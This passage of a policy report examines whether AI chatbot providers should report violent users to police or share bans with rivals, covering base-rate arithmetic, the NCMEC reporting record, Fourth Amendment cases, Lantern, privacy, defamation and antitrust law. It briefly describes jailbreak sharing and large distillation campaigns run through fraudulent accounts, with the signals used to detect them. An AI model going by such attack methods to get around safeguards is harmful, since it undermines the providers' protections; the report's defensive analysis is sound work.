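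Other supporters care most about who sets the rule. Helen Hayes, of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, wants a legal framework for what staff should do when they find credible signs of imminent harm, "not just a discretionary corporate judgment call". Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI* quotes her from the Globe and Mail. Laidlaw, however, expects that a statutory minimum would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had, under which it did not report Van Rootselaar. She would still like lawmakers to try for a better rule that covers serious concern about a threat even when it isn't imminent. But the company would still have to decide what counts as serious, so it would keep much of its discretion. A common rule would change more at companies that have no process, and it would give a regulator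 grounds to ask how a company reached its decision.

*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, from Hayes's own Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, cautions against a "reporting-first approach", which raises privacy concerns and problems under the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights, while neglecting how companies design their chatbots. The centre would rather have a regulator examine risk assessments and safety protocols. Hayes's framework could be part of that system, so the two positions are compatible. The centre is right to raise design, since a company can refer a conversation to the police only after the chatbot has had it.

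Michael Geist argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that finding dangerous users almost inevitably means analysing private exchanges. He sees little difference between a chatbot prompt and an email, a text message or a search. In a 2021 consultation, the Canadian government floated compulsory monitoring and rapid reports to police. Critics warned of over-reporting and surveillance of lawful speech, and anti-racism groups said that sharing more information with police would probably worsen the over-policing of racialised communities. The government's later bill exempted private messages.

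Supporters can answer that AI companies already read flagged conversations, and that Van Dort's model, like the American child-abuse statute, would not require anyone to search. That answer works only for a duty limited to threats companies already know about, and such a duty would miss many others. On New Year's Day 2025 a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven bystanders. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days earlier. An OpenAI investigator found the chats only after police had named him, so a duty to report known threats would not have applied in time.

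A duty to report only known threats would also give providers a reason not to look for them, the same incentive Lior saw in negligence law. De Mello Barreto (2025) points out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that providers could move to models that run on the user's own device, or to encryption that lets a model process text the provider can't read. Neither would be easy for a large chatbot today. Cutting the number of reviewers would be much easier, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

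### A worked example

Few people plan attacks, so even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless users. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real system.

Suppose a provider has one billion users, of whom 100 plan an attack in a given year. Its detector flags 90% of the planners and 0.01% of everyone else, which yields 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Reviewers forward 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones to the police. The police receive 72 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one report in 15 concerns a real planner.

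The general formula is:

share of reports that are true = (p × s × r) ÷ [(p × s × r) + ((1 − p) × f × g)]

Here p is the share of users who plan an attack. The detector flags a share s of these planners and a share f of harmless users. Reviewers forward a share r of the true flags and a share g of the false ones. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | True reports | False reports | Share true |
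|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Detector and reviewers never miss a planner | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.001% instead of 0.01% | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 users plan an attack instead of 100 | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| Cautious reviewers pass on 95% of true flags and 10% of false ones | 86 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

How often a harmless user gets through both stages, which is f multiplied by g, matters more than anything else a provider can control. In the example this happens to only one harmless user in a million, but there are ten million harmless users for each planner, so about ten get through for each one. Catching every planner would barely improve the result, while a tenfold cut in false flags would improve it greatly. The number of planners matters just as much, but a provider can't control it and nobody knows what it is.

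The last row shows what a heavy fine might do. If reviewers feared punishment for a missed report but not for a needless one, they would report doubtful cases, and police would learn of about 14 more planners and 9,000 more harmless people.

The example also supports Marple. A thousand false reports is a small number when spread across the world's police forces, and officers can filter them further. If a check of gun records and past incidents kept three-quarters of the true reports and 5% of the false ones, police would be left with 54 planners and 50 harmless people. Those odds are good enough for officers to visit and talk to each person, but poor for an armed raid.

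Van Dort's tipline would receive all 100,000 conversations, because providers would report whatever their algorithms flag, and its experts would do the filtering. Reviewing the conversations at half an hour each would take only about 25 full-time experts, so cost is not a major obstacle. But the private chats of about 100,000 harmless people would leave the company, compared with 1,000 if the company's own staff reviewed them first.

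The real figures could be much worse, because a person may send thousands of messages a year and the 0.01% error rate has to hold for all of them together.

### What compulsory child-abuse reports have produced

NCMEC, an American nonprofit, collects reports of child sexual exploitation for police through its CyberTipline. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, almost all from technology companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of them as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

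Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, investigated why many such reports lead nowhere. They interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff at platforms and NCMEC, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. Their interviewees valued the system highly, and it has led police to abused children. But officers were overwhelmed by the volume of reports and could not easily tell which to pursue first. Two reports might each describe a user who had uploaded a single illegal image, with no sign that investigating one would lead nowhere and investigating the other would uncover ongoing abuse.

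Interviewees put much of the blame on the companies. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, some executives won't spend engineers' time on completing the form properly, and new staff often don't know what police need. The penalties make this worse, because companies could face fines if they knew about illegal material and didn't report it. Shelby Grossman said in The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024) that companies report borderline content for this reason.

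NCMEC has since published figures on how common bad reports are, which interviews can't show. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* lists NCMEC's findings on eight companies that supplied 81% of the 2025 reports. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation. Police who gave feedback on Snapchat's reports found more than 80% of them unusable. Over 90% of the 135,000 reports from xAI at first lacked the user details police needed. xAI resubmitted them with more information after NCMEC complained to X Corp.

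Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items before using them to train AI models, and reported 1,098,047 as possible abuse material. People later checked the reports and found that only 4,376 were real, so Amazon retracted the other 99.6%. This is a real case of the worked example, since the software had flagged fewer than one item in a thousand. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had chosen an over-inclusive threshold to avoid missing anything. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, criticises it for flooding NCMEC with reports that were "useless at best".

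Amazon's reports also distorted the public picture of AI and child abuse. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025, about 7% of the total. Without Amazon's 1.1 million, the share falls to roughly 2%. Not every remaining report concerned an image made by AI, either. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* records more than 133,000 reports with too little information to show how anyone had used AI. Kale and colleagues cite a figure of more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material in early 2025. That figure is badly inflated, because Amazon filed about 380,000 AI-related reports in those months and none involved AI-generated images. OpenAI filed around 75,000 reports in the same period, but it may file several about one user, so that total isn't the number of offenders.

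Congress has tried something close to what supporters of compulsion want. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended companies' duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. To identify these offences, a company often has to judge intentions from a conversation. In 2025, enticement reports rose 158%, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose 323%. NCMEC credits the law with exposing hidden crimes. More than 800 of the enticement reports involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child, which is strong evidence that compulsion can give police information they badly need. Yet NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on these offences, and police could not pursue many of them.

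The quality of reports improved in 2026, but the fines don't explain this because they were already in place. In April, Senator Chuck Grassley published the failings of eight companies and demanded explanations. By August, NCMEC said that all eight had taken substantive measures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people check what it finds on the public web before it files a report. This account comes from Grassley's own office, but NCMEC had long complained about some of these companies without success. A duty to report violent users would probably need the same kind of public scrutiny, which would be impossible while OpenAI refuses to say how many people it refers to the police.

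A provider's mistake can harm an innocent user even when police behave sensibly. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images, and its reviewers saw no medical reason for them. Google closed his account and reported him. Police searched the account's contents under a warrant. The investigator couldn't reach him, because his email address and phone number both depended on the closed account. Police concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in 2022.

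Google's mistake involved a new photograph, which is harder to judge than one whose hash, or digital fingerprint, is already on a list. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash, so with a strict matching threshold, a match means people have already found essentially the same picture illegal. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

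No such list could exist for plans of violence. Two users can type the same sentence about a school, one for a novel and one for an attack, and the text alone won't show which is which. An abuse image is also illegal regardless of what its owner intends, whereas most conversations about violence with a chatbot are lawful. This makes a detector hard to test. If police visit someone and no attack follows, the provider can't tell whether the report was wrong or prevented an attack when it decides what to flag next time.

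### Why the US government can't simply order companies to search

Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, gave the Times a different reason to oppose compulsion. He said companies that had to do police work might become agents of the government, which would make their investigations unconstitutional searches. When a company searches its own systems for its own reasons, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply, and police may use what it hands over. If the company is searching on the government's behalf, courts may exclude the evidence.

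In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment can apply to private searches that the government encourages but does not require. Federal rules allowed railways to test workers for alcohol and drugs after certain safety violations. The Amendment applied to these tests because the government had removed legal barriers to them and made plain that it strongly preferred testing and wanted access to the results. A statute that ordered AI companies to scan conversations would go well beyond encouragement.

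That would not automatically make the scanning unlawful. The Court upheld the tests in *Skinner* because they served railway safety more than prosecution. That argument would be hard to make for a scheme designed to report users to the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and passed the results to police.

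The child-abuse statute avoids the problem because it doesn't order companies to search for abuse. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". De Mello Barreto notes that challenges to the statute have generally failed for this reason. Zadig's warning is therefore too broad. Congress could probably require companies to report threats of violence they know about, as long as it didn't order them to search. A law that punished companies for missing threats they should have noticed would bring the problem back, because they could comply only by searching.

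Reporting also creates legal problems for the body that receives the reports. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email and forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent, despite being a nonprofit, and that the analyst had searched further than AOL had. Ackerman still lost in the end, because the court accepted that the investigators had acted in good faith. NCMEC is the body best placed to improve the reports, but since the ruling it has been reluctant to tell companies what to look for, or even to write down good practice, in case its advice turns the companies into government agents too.

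In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had automatically reported four of the defendant's images without any employee opening them. A government agent then opened them without a warrant, and the appeals court threw out the defendant's conviction. Other appeals courts disagree about whether police can open a file without a warrant based only on a hash match, which identifies the file as a copy of a known image. For now, in the parts of the country that follow *Wilson*, police may need a warrant to open reported files that nobody at the company has viewed, which can slow an investigation.

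Van Dort's tipline would face problems under both rulings. A body that Congress created to screen threats for the police would look at least as governmental as NCMEC. If providers sent it whatever their algorithms flagged, its experts would often be the first people to read the conversation, much like the agent in *Wilson*. A text detector's flag is also legally weaker than a hash match, because no employee has ever seen an identical conversation. Requiring the provider's staff to read the messages first would solve most of these problems, but companies would lose the relief from hard decisions that Van Dort wants to offer them.

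All of this assumes that users have a constitutional interest in their chats. Older cases held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a business, such as bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to records of a mobile phone's location, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. De Mello Barreto thinks that chats are at least as revealing, but that the argument for protecting them is weaker in one respect, because people choose what to type while a phone records its location automatically.

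The usual remedy for an unlawful search is to exclude the evidence from trial, which doesn't stop an officer from visiting a suspect in time to prevent an attack. Someone who cares only about preventing the next shooting may accept a lost prosecution, but prosecutors and victims' families would see it differently. Canada's Charter also protects against unreasonable searches. Geist notes that when the Canadian justice department defended the government's earlier online harms bill as constitutional, it cited the bill's exemptions for private messages and proactive searches.

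### Whether the prospect of a report deters people from speaking

A person with violent thoughts may type them into a chatbot because they can't bring themselves to tell another person. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may say nothing or never ask for help they would have accepted. The evidence for this effect comes from settings other than chatbots.

Some of the evidence concerns curiosity rather than distress. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20 to 30% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries over the same period, and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. A strength of both studies is that they measured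 what people did rather than what they said they would do. But people were reacting to news of secret mass surveillance by a state. A rule that companies must report serious threats might frighten people less, or it might frighten them more because they tell chatbots so much.

A closer comparison comes from medicine. Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 Californian high-school students to hear recordings of a doctor's visit. When the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 53% said they would return, compared with 62% when the doctor promised confidentiality but explained its limits, and 72% when the promise was unconditional. Explaining the limits therefore put some teenagers off, but not as many as leaving confidentiality out altogether. The students were imagining a visit and most were presumably not in crisis, so the exact percentages won't carry over to chatbots, though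 the order of the three results is more likely to.

Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted duties for therapists like the one established in *Tarasoff*, and estimated that compulsory warnings raised homicides by 5%. He suggests that patients hold back or avoid treatment, and that therapists avoid dangerous patients. An effect that large is hard to believe, because only a small minority of killers are in therapy at the time, and therapists and patients would have to change their behavior enormously to raise the total by that much. States that adopted a duty may also have differed in other ways that affected violence. The study is still a reason to take the risk seriously, though its estimate is a poor basis for predicting how large the effect would be.

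Deterrence could also do some good with chatbots, since a person who stops asking a chatbot about weapons gets no more help from it. The people harmed would mostly be those who wanted to talk and were never going to hurt anyone, and providers would be less likely to notice the people who were. Providers already have the data to measure these effects. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might report threats to others to the police, so it could check whether users raised violent thoughts less often after that month, and whether fewer of those who did accepted a referral to a crisis service.

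## May AI providers warn one another about a banned user?

No American or European law flatly prohibits an AI provider from warning a competitor about a user it has banned. But American law may bar the provider from sharing the user's conversations, and accusing someone of a crime in a warning is legally risky in both the US and Europe. The largest American AI companies already tell each other about attacks on their models, but none has disclosed a shared list of named people.

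The risk to the user depends heavily on what the warning contains. An attack pattern, such as a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards against giving weapons advice, need not identify anyone. An account identifier, such as an email address or a payment card number, lets another company look for the same customer. A verdict adds the first company's conclusion about the customer, for example that he is planning a shooting. If the verdict is wrong, an innocent person could lose every AI account he has.

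### What AI companies share today

Leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would share information about safety risks and attempts to get around their safeguards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to check whether the companies had done so.

The main channel is now the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI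 Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

Most of this is about attack patterns. The agreement leaves some room for information about people, since its examples of threats include "potential threat actors" and members may use what they receive for "threat actor profiling". But it defines a threat as an attempt to break into a model or manipulate it, which doesn't cover someone who asks a chatbot about school floor plans. The Forum mentions no list of named users in its published descriptions, but the exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't rule one out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2025 that the details of how members use the agreement were unclear.

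Companies have gone further against rivals who copy their models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and American providers forbid competitors to do this with their products. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information that would help them detect distillation.

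In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that in June the company accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy but ordinary customer might send, so a provider can detect such a campaign only from the pattern across thousands of accounts.

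Bans did little to stop the copying, because the resellers who supplied the accounts replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic linked accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. In some cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors. Anthropic says it shares "technical indicators" with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also traced some accounts to specific researchers, but does not say that it gave their names to anyone.

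Providers do exchange traces of particular accounts when their own business is at stake. This is a weak precedent for warnings about violent users, because a lone user leaves no pattern across thousands of accounts and a competitor would have to judge him on very little evidence. A warning to other providers also wouldn't have caught Van Rootselaar's second account, which was with OpenAI itself.

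### Lantern and the GIFCT database

Social media companies have more experience of sharing such warnings. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, launched a programme called Lantern. A member that finds exploitation on its own service can upload information about it, called a signal. The signal prompts other members to check their own services, and they decide for themselves whether to act.

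The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 members, three of them financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals in 2025. About 96% were web addresses or file hashes, and only 6,941 (0.7%) were information about accounts.

Account signals can still be valuable. Meta shared web addresses and usernames connected to a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing abuse images. Roblox used this information to find other accounts linked to a user it had already banned. OpenAI's own system missed this kind of return by a banned user in the Tumbler Ridge case.

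Lantern's rules are meant to keep one company's mistake from spreading. Someone at the company must review the evidence before uploading a signal. A company that receives the signal must then investigate for itself, and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. When the suspected offender is a child, members take extra care to confirm that sharing is necessary, and the Tech Coalition helps them limit the signal to the company directly concerned.

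The Tech Coalition hired BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to assess the programme before its launch. Under the rules BSR describes, members may not accept contributions to the database from governments, and must disclose within 14 days any government attempt to gain access. These rules protect users and should also make it harder for a defendant to argue that members were searching on the government's behalf.

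BSR's most important warning was that the law could undermine the independent checks. A member that ignores a signal and later turns out to have hosted an abuser may have to defend that decision in court, so it might start acting on signals automatically. An AI provider warned about someone who later commits a mass shooting would face at least as much pressure. BSR also recommended an advisory board and told the Tech Coalition to look into outside audits and researcher access.

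It is hard to tell how well Lantern works. Members reported acting against at least 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of its signals (the same report elsewhere gives 31,485). The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gave 102,082 for the year before. The total fell by more than two-thirds while the number of actively engaged companies nearly doubled. Reporting is voluntary, so companies may have counted differently. But the Tech Coalition acknowledges a decline in account signals and wants members to share more recent ones, since old signals often concern activity that other companies have already dealt with.

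The larger gap is that Lantern's figures do not show how many signals members checked and rejected, or how many accounts they closed by mistake. The figures cover only accounts and content that members acted against. Human review at the first company does not always prevent mistakes, as when Google reported a San Francisco father over medical photographs of his son. If Google had shared his details, another company would have received a label and an identifier, but would not have learned that a nurse had asked for the pictures.

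The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, shares fingerprints of content rather than information about users. Members add hashes of terrorist images, videos and texts to a common database, check uploads against it, and decide under their own rules what to do about a match. GIFCT (2025) reports that the database held 408,000 distinct items in 2024. GIFCT also runs an alert system for attacks with a significant online element, such as a livestreamed shooting. Its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) records 14 activations of the system in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

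The legal scholar evelyn douek criticised such arrangements in 2020 as "content cartels", because a few large companies set a standard for everyone and outsiders can't inspect what they have listed. A hash also carries no context, so a war-crimes researcher's copy of an execution video matches just as a supporter's does. In its early years the database mainly covered groups under United Nations sanctions, so it included more Islamist material and less from the far right.

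AI providers could use a database like this for files that people upload to a chatbot, but not for conversations. Lantern is the closer model for warnings about users, though child exploitation is easier to recognise than a plan of violence.

### Communications privacy and data protection

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception lets a provider that expects a school attack send the user's messages to the police but not to another AI company. The Act's exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property fits a company trying to stop someone from copying its model much better than one trying to protect strangers from an attack.

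The Act limits the sharing of account records only when the recipient is a government agency. OpenAI could therefore give a scammer's email address to Anthropic freely, but would need an exception, such as an emergency, to give it to the FBI. OpenAI could not easily share what the scammer wrote, which Anthropic would need to judge the case for itself.

European law is stricter about accusations. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. Countries differ on how far this rule covers people who have not been convicted. British law expressly includes allegations. In the Netherlands, businesses generally need a licence from the data-protection authority to share a blocklist of suspected offenders. (A blocklist is a shared list of people, accounts or identifiers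 that members use to refuse or review access.) A provider takes less legal risk by reporting that an account sent 40,000 near-identical prompts than by calling the user a fraudster.

In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency calculated scores that banks relied on to refuse loans. The EU's Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts, if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a provider whose software labels a user as dangerous could be responsible under Article 22 when other companies close his accounts because of that label. The significant effect that the article requires is easier to show when he loses access to all the main services at once.

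### Defamation and competition law

A provider that wrongly tells another company that someone is planning a crime has made a damaging false statement about that person. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a construction company had filed for bankruptcy, and the US Supreme Court let a jury's $350,000 award stand. A confidential warning to five AI companies would reach the same number of recipients.

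Many American states protect statements that a company makes in good faith to others with a common interest in the subject. The protection usually disappears if the sender knew the statement was false, didn't care whether it was true, or spread it more widely than necessary. A provider can reduce the risk by sharing facts it can prove, such as the rule it applied and the date it closed the account. The immunity for reports to NCMEC doesn't cover warnings between companies about planned violence, nor does any comparable safe harbour.

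Competition law is the companies' main worry, at least publicly. When rivals agree to refuse a customer, American law may treat this as an illegal boycott. Two old Supreme Court cases are a good guide to what is allowed. In 1925 the court allowed cement makers to exchange details of builders who were fraudulently ordering more cement than their contracts entitled them to, because each maker remained free to decide how to respond. In 1941 it ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and held that the copying didn't excuse the boycott.

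AI companies that share signals but decide separately resemble the cement makers. If they agreed that a ban by one would bind all of them, they would look much more like the dress designers, particularly if the banned customer was a competitor accused of copying. Courts don't automatically condemn every joint refusal, and refusing to serve someone who used a stolen credit card would have an obvious justification, though a company's lawyers will prefer not to have to argue it.

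Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes his testimony, adds that the US government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and hasn't replaced them. New guidelines would help only partly, since they wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

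The article recommends a bill that its authors helped shape, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which four members of Congress introduced in July 2026. The bill would protect cooperation on six kinds of AI security risk from antitrust claims, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber weapons and model theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. None of the six covers a shooting planned with an ordinary gun or a romance scam. In those cases, antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle than privacy and defamation law, because a provider gains no commercial advantage when a rival turns away a violent customer.

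### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress has solved these problems for one kind of warning. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government despite any other law, including the Stored Communications Act. It protects them from lawsuits over sharing under its rules and, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains, from antitrust liability. Companies must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, so they may be able to leave in an attacker's own email address.

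The Act was in force on December 5, 2026. It had expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through a series of short extensions. The latest runs out on December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Industry groups want it renewed until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal without a measure restricting government pressure on social media companies, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported.

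When legal protection lapsed in 2025, sharing slowed but did not collapse, and companies brought in lawyers more often before sharing anything, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Established partners evidently keep sharing when their protection is in doubt, but AI providers that have never shared information about individual users are like the newcomers, so uncertainty may discourage them too.

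The Act covers attacks on computer systems, so it could protect a warning that a user was writing malware with Claude and launching it from a particular internet address. It excludes conduct that only breaks a service's consumer terms, which rules out a large share of bans, and it doesn't cover planned shootings or most scams. Experts disagree about whether it covers model copying, known as distillation. Daniel thinks the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add distillation explicitly, whereas Just Security describes current AI risks as outside the Act. The AI information-sharing centre that some have proposed would have to work within the same definitions unless Congress changed them.

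### Matching an account to a person

Even a lawful warning is useful only if the recipient can find the right user. A banned user who wants to come back can register a new email address in a minute. Changing a phone number, device or card is harder, but other people are also more likely to share these identifiers.

A shared blocklist could block the wrong person, because people can share or inherit the details used to identify a banned user. American phone companies reassign old numbers to new customers, so a blocklist entry for a number would pass to whoever got it next. When Kevin Lee and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University sampled 259 numbers that two carriers were offering to new customers in 2021, they found that 171 were still tied to previous owners' accounts on popular websites. Families share tablets, library patrons share computers, and one internet address can serve hundreds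 of mobile customers. A parent's card may pay for a teenager's account, so a ban on the teenager could lead other companies to block the parent.

Just Security cites a CNAS list of information that companies could share to combat model copying, including account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Together, these work well against thousands of coordinated accounts, where one false match changes little. For a single suspected person, a provider might reasonably require two strong matches, such as the same card and the same phone number, before a reviewer looks at the account. This would miss people who change both. Verified identity documents would match more reliably, but a shared database of passport details would attract thieves.

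Companies often propose to protect users by sharing hashes of their identifiers. The usual technique turns an email address into a string of characters that is always the same for that address. A company can hash its own customers' addresses and compare the results with the shared hashes, without receiving the original list. Changing one letter of the address produces a completely different string, so this doesn't catch someone who signs up with a different address.

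Hashing also gives only limited protection. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a single graphics card can hash them all in under a minute, so anyone who obtains the list can recover the numbers. Email addresses are more varied, but criminals can hash the billions that have already leaked and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but not members who hold the key. A better method, private set intersection, lets two companies find out which customers they have in common while learning almost nothing about the rest.

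Every method reveals matches, since finding them is the purpose. The recipient learns that its customer also used another company's chatbot and was banned there. Someone who talked to that chatbot about an illness or a marriage may not have wanted anyone to know even that much. European regulators will normally treat a hashed identifier used this way as personal data, so the rules on accusations still apply.

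### How mistakes spread

Sharing bans can make a harmless user far more likely to lose access to every provider. Suppose, for illustration, that five providers each have a 0.1% chance of wrongly banning her in a given year, and that their mistakes are independent. If each provider enforces only its own bans, the chance that she loses all five accounts is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. If a ban by any one provider binds all five, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

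If 100 million harmless people use all five services, about 499,000 of them receive at least one wrongful ban a year under either rule. Without sharing, nearly all of them lose one account and can still use the other four, while binding bans shut them all out of all five.

Real mistakes aren't independent, because a novelist who triggers one company's detector may well trigger another's. Suppose a user wrongly banned by a given provider has a 10% chance of being wrongly banned by each of the other four. The chance of losing access to all five then rises to one in ten million, or about ten people. That is still about 50,000 times smaller than under binding bans.

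Lantern's rule of separate review falls between these extremes, and how much it helps depends on how independent the reviewers are. The table assumes that each of the other four providers reviews a mistaken signal separately.

| What the other four providers do | Harmless people who lose all five accounts in a year |
|---|---|
| Review the signal and wrongly agree 10% of the time | About 50 |
| Review it but wrongly agree 90% of the time | About 330,000 |
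| Close the account automatically | About 500,000 |

A reviewer who sees only another company's verdict can judge it only by that company's reputation, and will tend to agree. If she can also look at what the user has done on her own service, she has a real chance of spotting a mistake. This is a good reason to share identifiers and a brief factual explanation of the ban, but leave out the verdict. Even careful review would still harm some wrongly banned people. If four other companies each reviewed the user and made the wrong decision 10% of the time, about a third of wrongly banned people would lose at least one more account, and staff at all four companies might read their private conversations during the review.

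Expiry dates limit how long mistakes accumulate. If binding bans never expired and nobody corrected them, 4.9% of the harmless users, or 4.9 million people, would have lost all five accounts after ten years. If each entry expired after a year, about 500,000 would be locked out at any one time, and if it expired after 90 days, about 120,000 would be. Expiry would also benefit dangerous users, but a provider could renew an entry if someone reviewed it again and found a current reason. It is reasonable to require that review for keeping a person on a list.

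Appeals would correct few wrongful bans because few people appeal. If wrongly banned people appealed as rarely as Anthropic's banned users did in early 2026 (about 3.5%) and always won, binding bans would still shut out about 480,000 of them a year. If each user instead received a proper explanation, half appealed and 80% of those won, the number would fall to about 300,000. Checking a random sample of shared entries would also find mistakes that nobody had appealed, and would give the scheme a measured error rate, which Lantern lacks.

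The number of mistakes also depends on what providers share. Passing on every ban, including those for living in an unsupported country, would send other companies many useless entries and cause more mistakes. A provider should send a warning only after a human reviewer has found good evidence of serious harm. If that harm is an imminent attack, the provider should tell the police first, because they can look for a gun, which another AI company can't do. Warnings between companies make more sense for organised fraud and for people who keep returning under new accounts.

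A wrongly listed user needs to know where the warning came from. If a second company tells her only that she broke its rules, she will appeal to the wrong place. European data-protection law generally requires a company that receives personal data from someone else to tell the person within a month that it has the data and where the data came from. The company can withhold this information if disclosing it would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data, and providers would probably invoke that exception often. In the United States, a body that compiled a list of people for AI providers might count as a consumer reporting agency, like the firms that supply credit reports. If it did, people could dispute an entry and would normally get an answer within 30 days.

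Corrections must also reach every company that received the original warning. Otherwise, someone who wins an appeal against the first company remains banned by the others that relied on its warning. European law requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to inform everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A shared system could do this automatically and require each recipient to reconsider any ban that relied on the entry.

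## What does the record of banks show about duties to detect and report crime?

American banks have had to file suspicious activity reports since 1996, and financial companies now file millions of them a year. Investigators use the reports heavily in cases they already have open, but few cases start with one. The law also gives banks protections that AI providers mostly lack, but it gives very little protection to customers whom banks wrongly suspect. In Britain, a newer duty to refund fraud victims seems to have made banks better at preventing fraud, though it is hard to say by how much.

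### Duties and the protections that come with them

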